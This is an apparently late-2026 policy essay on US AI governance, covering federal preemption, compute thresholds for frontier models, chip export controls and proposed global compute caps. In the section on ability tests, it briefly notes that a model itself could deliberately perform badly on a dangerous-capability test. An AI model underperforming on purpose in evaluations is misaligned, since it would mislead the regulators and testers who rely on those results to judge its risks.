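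A federal floor allows any state to respond first. Companies often apply the strictest state's rule everywhere because it is cheaper than running several systems, so one legislature can change practice nationally. Illinois enacted its audit law less than eight weeks after announcing it. States do not always use this freedom well, though. New York and Illinois copied California's weak definition of an incident, and California did not correct it after the breach.

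A federal floor also creates disputes over which law is more protective. An annual audit by a firm the company chooses and a six-monthly review by a licensed verifier examine different things, so it isn't obvious that either is stricter. Medical privacy law offers a partial solution. Federal rules override weaker state laws but leave "more stringent" ones in place, and the health department defined that phrase in a regulation. Trahan could ask Commerce to define it for AI, though a hostile administration might do so narrowly.

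Once a law exists, the floor seems better for keeping up with AI because it does not rely on one government staying attentive. But it also makes the law harder to pass. Companies and Republicans have supported federal rules largely to replace state ones, and a floor offers them much less. Jung argues that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise, and after November the same is true of any federal AI law.

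The most promising compromise may be a federal standard that overrides state laws only under certain conditions. Congress could let state laws continue until the matching federal duties were in force, limit preemption to the companies that the federal law actually regulates, and have preemption end automatically if the government missed its deadlines or Congress did not renew it. Companies would have a single national standard unless preemption ended, in which case states could regulate again.

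## The compute threshold as a legal trigger

The FRONTIER Act and the state laws it would override impose no duties on a company until it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a separate legal category for the most advanced AI systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. Most lawmakers have used training compute to decide which systems belong in that category.

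### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Training compute is simple to calculate. An Nvidia A100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI, can perform about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in about a year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating by this measure.

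Their best argument concerns timing. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them in detail and know roughly how much compute they will use before they begin. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. A law meant to protect a model from theft during training needs a trigger that works before training starts. A cloud provider can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

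Compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, assuming a low rental price for chips and leaving out staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares startups and universities, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also counted as an advantage.

The link between training compute and danger is looser. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that when companies improved their models mainly by training bigger ones,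 regulators could roughly predict the next advance by tracking chips and energy.

### 10^26 in America and 10^25 in Europe

According to *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), no policy gave a reason for choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a larger or smaller number. At the time, Sara Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that trains language models, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*.

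GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, by the usual estimate. Biden's threshold of 10^26 was about five times higher, so his reporting duties would apply to the next generation of models. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 and so covers GPT-4 and similar models.

American legislators kept Biden's compute threshold but changed the conditions attached to it. SB 1047 paired it with a minimum training cost, the state laws that passed paired it with a revenue test, and the FRONTIER Act adds a test of spending on AI development. Keeping one threshold spares companies from having a model that counts as frontier in only some states, but coverage still depends on a number chosen for the models of 2023.

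Unlike SB 53, the EU's law also allows exceptions to its threshold in both directions. A company whose model exceeds 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", though the company can try to show otherwise. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as its abilities or number of users.

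### Which models exceed the thresholds

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It estimates compute from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If a company reveals none of this, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. This method assumes that ability reflects compute, which critics of thresholds dispute. It will overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient model.

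Epoch AI used these methods to identify 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a number that must have grown since. The first model it estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's order. Apparently, then, no model released while the order was in force exceeded its main threshold. The order still had some use, because it also required companies to report planned and ongoing training.

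Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. It warned that the growing number of models could strain regulators and burden many more developers. The revenue conditions in the state laws reduce this problem, since a few rich companies will probably train many of these models.

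### How better algorithms weaken a fixed number

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year, but the models that stay below it also become more capable. Researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of this improvement range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

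If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls r-fold a year, then what once took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / r^t after t years:

| Years later | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, a little over three years after Biden signed his order. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, a developer could by then use about 3 × 10^24 operations to train a model that would have required 10^26 in October 2023. At 6-fold a year, it would need only about 3 × 10^23. Even the EU's lower threshold would not automatically cover either model.

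The 60-fold rate is hard to believe over three years, because it would let a single A100 match a 10^26 training run in two and a half weeks. The highest estimates may describe short periods or particular kinds of ability, so the first two columns are a better guide for legislators.

Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold, but doubt regulators would have to lower it as quickly as efficiency improves. An ability can become less dangerous as people adapt to it, for example if companies use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences can take years to develop.

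How much the decay matters depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators want to learn about dangers nobody has seen before, they mainly need to cover the newest models. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4- or 5-fold a year, so the biggest new models will be well above 10^26 operations. A law meant to control a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, also has to cover smaller and cheaper models as they gain that ability.

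### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

Even the newest models do not always use the most compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Every earlier numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much as the one before. If OpenAI had continued that trend, GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

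Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers once used about 100 times more compute for it than for the stages that followed. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training, which taught models to reason through problems step by step. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about 10-fold without losing performance, though the exact saving is uncertain and varies by benchmark.

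Epoch gives an example in which a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get equal results with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, the total would fall from about 3 × 10^26 operations to about 3 × 10^25. A model with the same abilities would go from well above the American threshold to well below it.

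Epoch also found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which would be less than about 6 × 10^25 operations. So when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, several of the most capable models on the market were probably not "frontier models" under it.

OpenAI chose this route partly because it was in a hurry. Its competitors were ahead in coding, and it would have needed more time, data and experiments to use the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch expected the exception to be temporary, because spending on reinforcement learning was growing fast and would soon make up much of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

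California was better prepared for this change than it would have been had it followed Heim and Koessler's advice. In 2024 they recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and they thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip generations. SB 53 also counts compute from the later stages.

### Inference and distillation

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference compute, the compute a model uses when it runs. Yet a reasoning model such as o1 usually solves more problems if it has longer to think. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, claimed in 2024 that this approach was like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Independent research that Hooker cites gives a much lower estimate, that a group of such enhancements was worth between 5 and 20 times the original training compute.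 Even a 5-fold gain would let a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations match one trained with 10^26.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's ability. But customers decide how much inference compute to use after the model is released, and a weak chatbot with a hundred million users may use far more in total than a dangerous model with a few hundred. A legislature could instead count the most compute a model may use on one task, but a developer can change that limit at any time, so it could no longer determine its legal status before training.

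Distillation is a further problem for the threshold, because a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a large "teacher" can learn much of what the teacher can do with a fraction of the compute. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think it unlikely that OpenAI's mini models used 10^26 operations. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large one.

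Fine-tuning another company's published weights can save even more compute, since it usually takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The EU partly addresses such shortcuts by letting the Commission use benchmarks and other evidence to classify a small model, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

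### Which compute counts

Heim and Koessler noted that there was no standard method for measuring training compute. They thought the details were not critical, because training runs were growing so fast that small differences would hardly matter. That is true of a model at 10^27, but not of one just below 10^26, which is where a company that wants to avoid regulation would try to stay. Ball and Ramakrishnan, and Hooker, list several cases in which the answer is unclear:

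- A developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one. The EU's guidance counts the compute that generated the data, but it does not clearly say whether the compute that trained the large model counts too.
- A training run fails, and the developer restarts it from an earlier point.
- A model keeps learning after release, so that running it is also training it.
- A system combines several models that the developer trained separately.
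- A covered model invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model with less than 10^26 operations.

The last case is becoming more realistic as companies automate their own research. It is also unclear whether experiments should count toward the threshold. According to Epoch AI, they used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. If a law counted only the final run, a company could stay under the threshold by doing more of its work in experiments. But if it counted all experiments, regulators would have to decide which ones contributed to which model.

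Narrow definitions can also be easy to avoid. Biden's threshold of 10^23 operations applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half the total. She also found that one biology model had already exceeded the threshold about sixfold without appearing more dangerous than earlier ones.

### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defence

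Hooker concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued mainly that compute has become a poor guide to performance. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat the older Falcon model with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also argued that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word much better than they predict which dangerous abilities will appear, so nobody can say how much compute makes a model dangerous.

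Some of this evidence is consistent with compute being important. A small model can take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses more data, and comparisons between old and new models mostly show that methods improve. When two companies use equally good methods, the one with more compute usually still gets the better model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, though GPT-5 has since weakened that claim.

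Heim and Koessler largely agree with Hooker that compute is a crude measure, but they think it is good enough for a first filter. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead to notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results should then decide which safeguards the company needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute should not directly decide high-stakes questions. Most of the laws described so far fit this idea. Even SB 1047 used compute only to decide who had to assess a model, and barred a release only if an unreasonable risk remained.

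The defence of compute as a first filter works for harmless models above the threshold. Their developers do some unnecessary paperwork, and later tests can show that stricter measures are not needed. The defence is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to test them. This was the stronger part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047. If compute is only a first filter, legislators should set the threshold low and keep the duties light, as Heim and Koessler's own reasoning implies. After 2024, American legislators kept the duties light but left the threshold where Biden had set it.

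### Thresholds that change

The simplest fix is to update the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended checking every couple of months whether Biden's thresholds needed to change. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law. California's process is much slower because the legislature has to pass any change. A change passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, and at the rates above, the compute needed for a given ability would fall another 3- to 6-fold during that year.

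Regulators also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make smaller models more capable. But they also allow more small companies to train such models, and a lower threshold would cover those companies too. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases, which protects small developers but rules out the reductions that better algorithms make necessary.

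Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, such as the top 5% to 10% of models released each year, ranked by several measures of risk. The EU already defines the risk of poverty relative to median income, so the poverty line rises with incomes. A relative threshold would always cover some current models without a new vote. But a company would not know whether the law applied to it until others had released their models, and a dangerous model could drop out of the top group just because newer ones were more powerful.

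### Tests of ability

A legal trigger based on what a model can do would reflect its danger more closely than a compute threshold does. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal government's AI testing centre define such a trigger and keep the definition current. The testing centre has a small budget and no permanent head, which makes that difficult for now.

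Heim and Koessler give reasons why ability tests are hard to use as a first trigger. Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can prove it lacks one, and small changes in a test's wording can change the results. A company, or a model itself, could deliberately do badly on a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous findings brought a company under regulation, it would have a reason not to look for them.

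These objections are much weaker if tests are an extra way to bring a model under the law. A government could keep the compute threshold and also have the power to designate a smaller model if independent testers found it could, for example, carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer could refuse to run its own tests, but it could not stop outsiders from testing a released model.

### Rules aimed at companies

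In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Dean Ball, who went on to work in the Trump White House, called Biden's threshold "a plausible first draft" for getting the main AI companies to talk to the government, but not for costlier rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan later proposed regulating the companies that develop advanced AI instead of individual models. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

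They compare AI companies to banks, which American regulators often supervise as whole institutions because their products change quickly and a failure inside the company can make a safe product dangerous. Such a regulator could examine how a developer protects its algorithms, screens its employees and uses its models internally. Legislators would no longer have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company would report regularly on all its models and any major new risks.

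A trigger based on spending is also easier to apply. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025, so OpenAI would clearly be covered whether or not GPT-5 used 10^26 operations. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already deal with that tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and few companies are large enough to try it.

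The FRONTIER Act already contains a spending test, but its main duties apply only to companies that also meet the revenue test and the compute threshold. Treating compute and spending as alternatives would be more protective. The law would then cover a company that trained a model above 10^26 operations or spent more than a set amount, so a rich developer would still be covered if it found a more efficient training method. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's expert group, describes all useful thresholds as compromises between what legislators care about and what they can measure, and this would also be true of a combination.

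Small developers remain the hardest case. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year and the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite for AI chips. Matching the abilities of a model that cost $70 million to train would then cost about $1 million three years later. No sensible spending threshold would cover the company that paid for that training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this problem. If dangerous abilities spread that widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced AI to defend it. They doubt that restrictions on owning or using powerful models would work for long without close cooperation between governments.

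## Controls on AI chips

The United States restricted AI chips before it tried to regulate AI models. On 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department limited exports of the most powerful chips to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) on the grounds that China was using civilian technology to modernise its armed forces. The bureau has since rewritten the rules several times, often in response to how chip companies and their customers reacted.

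### Why chips are easier to control than models

A developer needs thousands of leading AI chips to train a frontier model. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and officials can count them and stop them at a border. Model weights are harder to control because anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost.

Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of those sold outside China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. Three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can detect, withhold and measure compute much more easily than data or algorithms.

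The United States can also control chips that never enter the country. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, a chip made abroad needs an American licence if its makers used certain American technology or software. These rules cover the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts its rules from the usual notice, comment period and delay. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The bureau issued the rule first and answered the public comments a year later. Some companies complained that only a few specialists could understand the rule.

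### How a rule defines a restricted chip

An exporter has to be able to tell from a chip's specifications whether it needs a licence. The bureau's main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second the chip can theoretically perform. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the formula counts it twice. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. If a chip can handle several sizes, the formula's highest result is used.

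Nvidia's A100, for example, can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just above the bureau's limit of 4,800. The newer H100 and H200 each have a TPP of about 16,000.

### The first controls and the redesigned chips

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached the limit of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so slow links make a chip less useful for training. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold them the H800, a version of the H100 with similarly slowed links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

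The bureau took a year to respond. In October 2023 it stopped using link speed as a test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a limit on "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Chips with a density of 5.92 or more were restricted if their TPP was at least 1,600. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), this was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. A chip with half the A100's area and half its TPP would be restricted, because its TPP would be only 2,496 but its density would still be about 6.0.

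The revision also extended the licence requirement to many more countries and to companies anywhere whose parent is Chinese.

Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the revised controls began for a chip of its density. The H100 can be 3.3 to 6.7 times faster than the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025). But the 2023 rule did not limit memory, and the H20's memory was fast. Fast memory matters a great deal when running a model, so the H20 became more valuable as companies moved towards reasoning models, which use more inference compute.

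A fixed limit on chips ages differently from a fixed threshold for training compute. As manufacturers improve their best chips, the ones China can buy without a licence fall further behind, even if the bureau does nothing. Better algorithms weaken the limit by letting Chinese developers do more with the chips they have.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau issued on 13 January 2025, extended the controls to the whole world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries could import advanced chips without limit. The bureau would normally refuse licences for Macau and for 23 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 49,000 H100s, which it could increase by making security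 commitments to Washington.

The rule also required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The older controls on China remained, but the department did not say what would replace the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) noted. The exemption that had let Biden's officials issue the rule without first proposing it for public comment also made it easy for their successors to drop it.

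### Sales of the H20 and H200

The Trump administration changed its policy on individual chips several times. It stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, objected that the H20 was far better than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity. He proposed a limit that would move with China's own abilities and stay just ahead of them. This would keep the rule current, but officials would need frequent, reliable estimates of what Chinese factories could produce.

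In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Both his first administration and Biden's had refused China the most powerful American AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption that the bureau would refuse a licence with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and that China and Macau will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers. An independent American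 laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figures on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

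If all 879,000 were H200s running at full speed, they would together reach 10^26 operations in under a day and a half. Tencent's share would take about eight days. Real training runs achieve only part of a chip's theoretical speed, and approved chips may not be delivered. By May, Chinese buyers had not received any H200s. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

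### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could apparently still rent time on them in a data centre in another country. In the October 2023 revision, the bureau asked for comments on customers who might rent computing power to train large models with dangerous abilities. It issued a rule 37 months later, on 16 November 2026.

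The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their operator later rents such a company access above the limit. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

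Twelve million TPP is the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at full speed, these chips would need about ten months to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and more than four years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit is therefore strict by the standards of frontier training.

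The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where buyers with prior approval are exempt. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the department stopped defending it.

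The bureau's authority over rentals is uncertain. It previously told companies that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which is likely to surprise many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A data centre that relied on the earlier advice has a strong argument but would have few ways to make it in court, because Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary judicial review.

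The announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The long delay may therefore have been due more to policy disagreement than to the difficulty of drafting.

On 23 November the department also added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents had investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025.

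### The chip bills in Congress

Almost every limit described so far is a Commerce Department rule that a president can have changed. Three bills that Congress may attach to its annual defence bill would put limits on AI chips into statute:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
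- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Such checks could also help governments verify limits on training.
- The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies that sell chipmaking equipment to China, then apply American restrictions to foreign companies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). That version gave Congress the power to block chip exports and banned Blackwell sales for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). A November draft made the ban on the most advanced chips permanent. The ban in the latest version lasts at least 18 months, according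 to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By November the White House was contributing language on overseas data centres, though it had not endorsed the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

In early December 2026, the defence bill still needed final passage in both chambers and Trump's signature. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version on 14 July over military action involving Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House approved its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. Negotiators from the two chambers then worked on a joint text. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose consent they needed, agreed to include the three chip bills.

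Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, so the chip bills have much better odds of passing than the FRONTIER Act. In 2025, however, Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's authorisation. The act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips.

### What the controls have achieved

Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls, so the evidence for their effect is indirect. Smuggling is the hardest part to measure. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Smuggling 140,000 chips would be a serious breach of the controls, but that is only about a sixth of the number that the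 Commerce Department approved for legal sale in the six months to May 2026.

China seems to have much less compute than the United States. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI computing clusters, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China had 15%, though the data covered only a minority of the world's clusters. Moolenaar estimated that year that Huawei's manufacturing partner would make about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B AI chips, while American companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors. These chips differ in power, so the counts give only a rough idea of the gap.

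The controls appear to have done less to hold back Chinese models. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that, on its index of many benchmarks, the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If time horizons double every four months, a seven-month lag is a little over a threefold difference in time horizon. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the American lead on a popular ranking based on users' votes had shrunk from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% a year later.

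These results do not show that the controls failed. The 2022 rule left the H800 on sale for a year, and the H20 remained legal until April 2025, so Chinese developers trained many of these models on chips they had bought legally. Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of how many people a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, both of which require a lot of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that access to advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. His complaint is some of the better evidence that the controls had an effect, since he had little reason to exaggerate their strength.

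### Lost sales and Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that the controls cost American companies money they could have spent on research. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion in the quarter when the US government stopped sales of the H20, and it now tells investors not to expect revenue from China. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about half. Critics also expect Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips to write their software for Huawei's, which would give Huawei the customers it needs to improve its chips and eventually compete abroad.

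Nvidia did lose those sales, but it has grown enormously without them, and demand elsewhere has often exceeded what it could make. Even with H200 shipments stopped, it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland.

The claim that controls spur Chinese chipmaking is harder to dismiss, but selling more chips would probably not have persuaded China's government to give up on making its own. China set up a third state investment fund for its chip industry in 2024, worth about $47 billion, but it had created the first in 2014, eight years before the controls. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington allowed its sale. Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China, which suggests that domestic chips were not an adequate substitute, although some applicants may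 have asked for more than they expected to sell.

Moolenaar argued that Huawei's apparent progress came from chips it had obtained illegally from abroad, and that its next product would be worse once it had to rely on Chinese factories. If he is right, controls on chipmaking equipment matter at least as much as controls on chips. The equipment controls have been looser. Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn* reports that, according to a House inquiry, Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of advanced equipment from American, Dutch and Japanese makers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Foreign companies could often sell equipment that their American competitors were barred from selling. The MATCH Act would narrow that gap, although its sponsors have already replaced a ban on servicing machines in China with a requirement to get permission first.

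Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Building a chip industry takes a decade or more, so if the most important advances in AI come soon, limiting China's supply of chips for a few years may be worth facing a stronger Chinese competitor in the 2030s. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly has more reason to keep China buying American chips.

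## Limits on training compute versus regulation of hardware

Export controls limit which countries and companies can get AI chips, but not what American companies do with theirs. A compute cap would limit that use by banning any training run above a stated number of operations, whoever carries it out. No American law described so far contains such a cap, because the 10^26 threshold only triggers legal obligations.

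### Proposals for a cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of compute. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes that chips report their use to an international agency, which could lower the compute limit to make up for better algorithms.

The most detailed proposal comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

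- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments have 120 days to list these clusters.
- Research that would make training much more efficient is illegal.

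The cap is a hundredth of the American threshold and about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They expect the ban to last for decades if necessary and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

### From operations to chips

A cap counts operations, but inspectors have to look for chips. An H100 can theoretically perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs achieve less, so suppose that a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the maximum. In 90 days it would perform

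4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

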